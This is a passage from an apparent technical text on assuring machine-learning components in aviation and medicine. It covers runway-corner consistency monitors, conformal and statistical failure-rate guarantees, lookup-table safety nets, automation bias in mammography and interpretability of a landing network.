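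Suppose the runway is 40 metres wide and 1,500 metres long, the aircraft is level and on the centreline, and the camera's constant $c$ is 900 pixels. If the network places the near corners 72 pixels apart, the near end is

$$\frac{900 \times 40}{72} = 500 \text{ metres}$$

away. The far end must then be 2,000 metres away and should appear 18 pixels wide. Now suppose the network mistakes a marking two-thirds of the way along the runway for the far end, and places the far corners 24 pixels apart. The width is off by 6 pixels. If its standard deviation is 1 pixel, an error this large would occur by chance about twice in a billion images, so the monitor rejects the prediction.

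The full system does not assume that the aircraft is level or on the centreline. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. The software finds the pose that fits the corners best and calculates where each coordinate should be in that pose. It then compares these values $\hat{y}_i$ with the network's predictions $y_i$:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

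The network outputs the standard deviations $\sigma_i$, which are larger for difficult images. If they are well calibrated, meaning that they match the actual errors, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that $T$ exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. This is too many for a landing, because an approach from 6,000 metres at 70 metres per second produces about 2,600 images at 30 images per second, and so two or three false alarms. A practical system would need a higher threshold, or several alarms in a row before it acts.

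On images from LARD, the distribution of $T$ closely matched the theory. When Valentin and colleagues artificially misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, $T$ clearly separated these predictions from the ordinary ones. They did not test $T$ on other kinds of artificial error. They also warn that the check works less well when the errors at different corners are correlated. For example, if the network shifts every corner ten pixels to the left, both widths stay the same, and the software will calculate that the aircraft has turned by about 0.6 degrees. Perfectly marked corners on a parallel runway of the same size would also pass the check.

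Other checks can catch some of these errors. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a landing system with a monitor that also checks whether the runway is the expected one and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. Software elsewhere on the aircraft compares the result with satellite and radio guidance.

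A harder problem is that the network learned its standard deviations from data, so they may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The monitor will miss errors if the deviations are too large and raise too many alarms if they are too small.

### Statistical guarantees for a full detector

The network that predicts corners depends on the detector that first draws a box around the runway. These detectors are currently too large to verify in full, but engineers can enlarge the boxes until they are likely to contain the whole runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, did this for two YOLO detectors. They measured how far the true runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box on a set of calibration images, then used these errors to choose a margin for each side. If $\alpha$ is the permitted failure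 rate, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{enlarged box contains the true box}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The researchers chose $\alpha = 30\%$ and divided it equally among the four sides, so each side could fail in at most 7.5% of cases. With 199 calibration images, for example, the margin for a side would be the 185th smallest of its 199 errors.

The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. The original detectors scored 97 to 98% on a standard measure of precision, but only about 1% when the measure also required a box to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised the second score to 53 to 57%.

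A 70% guarantee is far too weak for landing an aircraft. To reach 99.9%, each side of the box could fail in only 0.025% of cases, and the method would need at least 3,999 calibration images to calculate a margin, while the study's test set had 2,315. The guarantee is also an average, so a detector could meet the 70% target by succeeding on 90% of nearby runways and 50% of distant ones. The margins also cannot help if the detector misses the runway and draws no box.

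Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous cargo aircraft at the company Xwing, instead estimated how often their detector would fail across the operational design domain. They described each situation $s$ by its distance from the runway and its glide slope, and assumed a probability density $p(s)$ for how common each situation is. The failure probability is then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbf{1}[\text{detector fails in } s]\; p(s)\, ds,$$

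where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Their statistical verifier fits a simple model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulated tests, so that it finds the boundary between success and failure quickly. They deliberately stopped one example after 33 rounds, with an estimate of $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$. The requirement was $10^{-4}$ per approach. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the requirement.

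Random testing would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of $10^{-4}$. The statistical verifier needs far fewer because it assumes that similar situations have similar results. It could miss a small, isolated group of failures, such as those caused by low sun at one airport. It therefore estimates the failure rate but, unlike conformal prediction, does not guarantee a limit on it. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulator matches real flights, which Durand and colleagues recommend checking with flight tests.

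Both methods assume that future images will resemble the ones used to calibrate or test the detector. A company can make this more likely by limiting where it flies. Durand and colleagues propose training on every runway the aircraft is expected to use, including alternates, which they call "healthy" overfitting. This training would not prepare the detector for new weather or for construction beside a familiar runway.

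### Safety nets

A network that meets every proved property can still give a wrong answer. A safety net is a simpler function that engineers can fully check and that takes over where the network is wrong. In the two collision-avoidance systems that Christensen and colleagues built, described in an earlier chapter, the safety net is the table of stored exceptions.

The horizontal system takes up 4.8 mebibytes. The vertical one takes up 223, and stored exceptions account for more than 99% of that. Both fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a workstation, both responded in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the real system needs only about one advisory per second.

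Christensen and colleagues argue that the design meets several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance. One objective requires a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, but here the software has checked every permitted input, so none remain unseen.

This argument holds only because the software rounds each measured state to a grid point. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that also covered the states between grid points. Its developers divided a simplified version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each one. Wherever they could not prove agreement, the system used the table. This is a good use of formal verification because a failed proof makes the system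 larger instead of leaving those states uncovered.

A full-scale system would be much harder to fit into memory. The researchers estimate that each part of the real vertical system has about 130 million states, 32 times as many as in their version. If the network's error rate stayed the same, the exceptions would take about 7 gibibytes in the current format. They expect a more compact format to reduce this more than tenfold, but the exceptions would still take hundreds of megabytes.

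### When no simpler function exists

A safety net of this kind needs a complete reference and a manageable number of inputs, and runway detection has neither. However, the fallback can do a different job that is easier to assure than finding the runway, such as flying a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending and climbs away. An autopilot can do this without a camera. The aircraft then has to try again or land elsewhere, so the fallback works only if the aircraft has enough fuel and the network does not fail too often.

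The harder part is knowing when to switch. The risk that remains is

$$P(\text{unnoticed error}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{error}).$$

If the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those errors, one approach in 100,000 has an undetected error. But if the errors mostly occur in haze that also makes the monitor less reliable, it might miss half of them, and the risk would rise to one in 2,000. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the monitor catches the network's errors, not only how well it performs on ordinary images.

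For lesion segmentation, the fallback is usually a radiologist. Unlike a table of exceptions, a radiologist can do the whole task and recognise problems that no engineer thought to list. But a radiologist may be influenced by seeing the network's output, which does not affect the table's answers.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

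The experiment tested categories rather than outlines, so these percentages may not apply to segmentation. But it shows that a radiologist's accuracy when working alone is a poor estimate of how many of a network's mistakes they will catch. Suppose a network misses 10% of lesions, and a radiologist reading independently would miss 15% of those. Together they miss 1.5% of all lesions. If the radiologist sees the network's outlines first and then misses 60% of the lesions it missed, together they miss 6%. A hospital could avoid much of this increase by having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the outlines, but would lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

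### Looking inside a runway network

A network may also get the right answers for the wrong reasons, and a monitor that checks only its outputs may not detect this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) examines what a corner-finding network represents internally. The network divides each image into a grid of 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers found 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, in these numbers and approximated each patch's description as a combination of at most eight atoms.

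They then sorted the atoms into content, such as runway edges, and style, such as the colours of one simulator. An atom counts as content if it is active about equally often in images from all four sources (X-Plane, Google Earth, ArcGIS and Bing Maps). An atom active in 9 to 11% of patches from every source probably responds to something the sources share, while one active in 38% of X-Plane patches and almost nowhere else probably responds to X-Plane's graphics. The researchers set the cutoff at the median, so half of the atoms count as content by definition.

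About 82% of the weight in the network's final step fell on content atoms and 18% on style. The paper's abstract describes the content share as "almost all", which overstates it. The share also did not distinguish a better network from a worse one. A second network, trained from scratch, put 80% of its weight on content, but its mean error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

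The researchers also built a monitor that looks for 34 of the atoms and rejects the image if too few are active. Given one image that contains the runway and one cropped so that all four corners are missing, the monitor scores the first higher 96% of the time. It is a useful addition to the corner check because it can detect when the network has found nothing to base its answer on. But detecting a missing runway is much easier than detecting a slight error in one corner.

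Valentin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. If all four sources share an irrelevant feature, such as clear skies, the method will count it as content. It would also count the grass beside every runway in the previous chapter's example. The researchers did not remove individual atoms to see whether the predicted corners moved, so they have not shown what causes the network's answers. They studied only one task and one type of network, and they have not yet tested whether the atoms stay the same after retraining.

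For now, the method may be most useful for deciding what to verify. An engineer who looked through the patches that activate each atom might notice one that responds to grass, and could then attempt the previous chapter's proof about ground colour.
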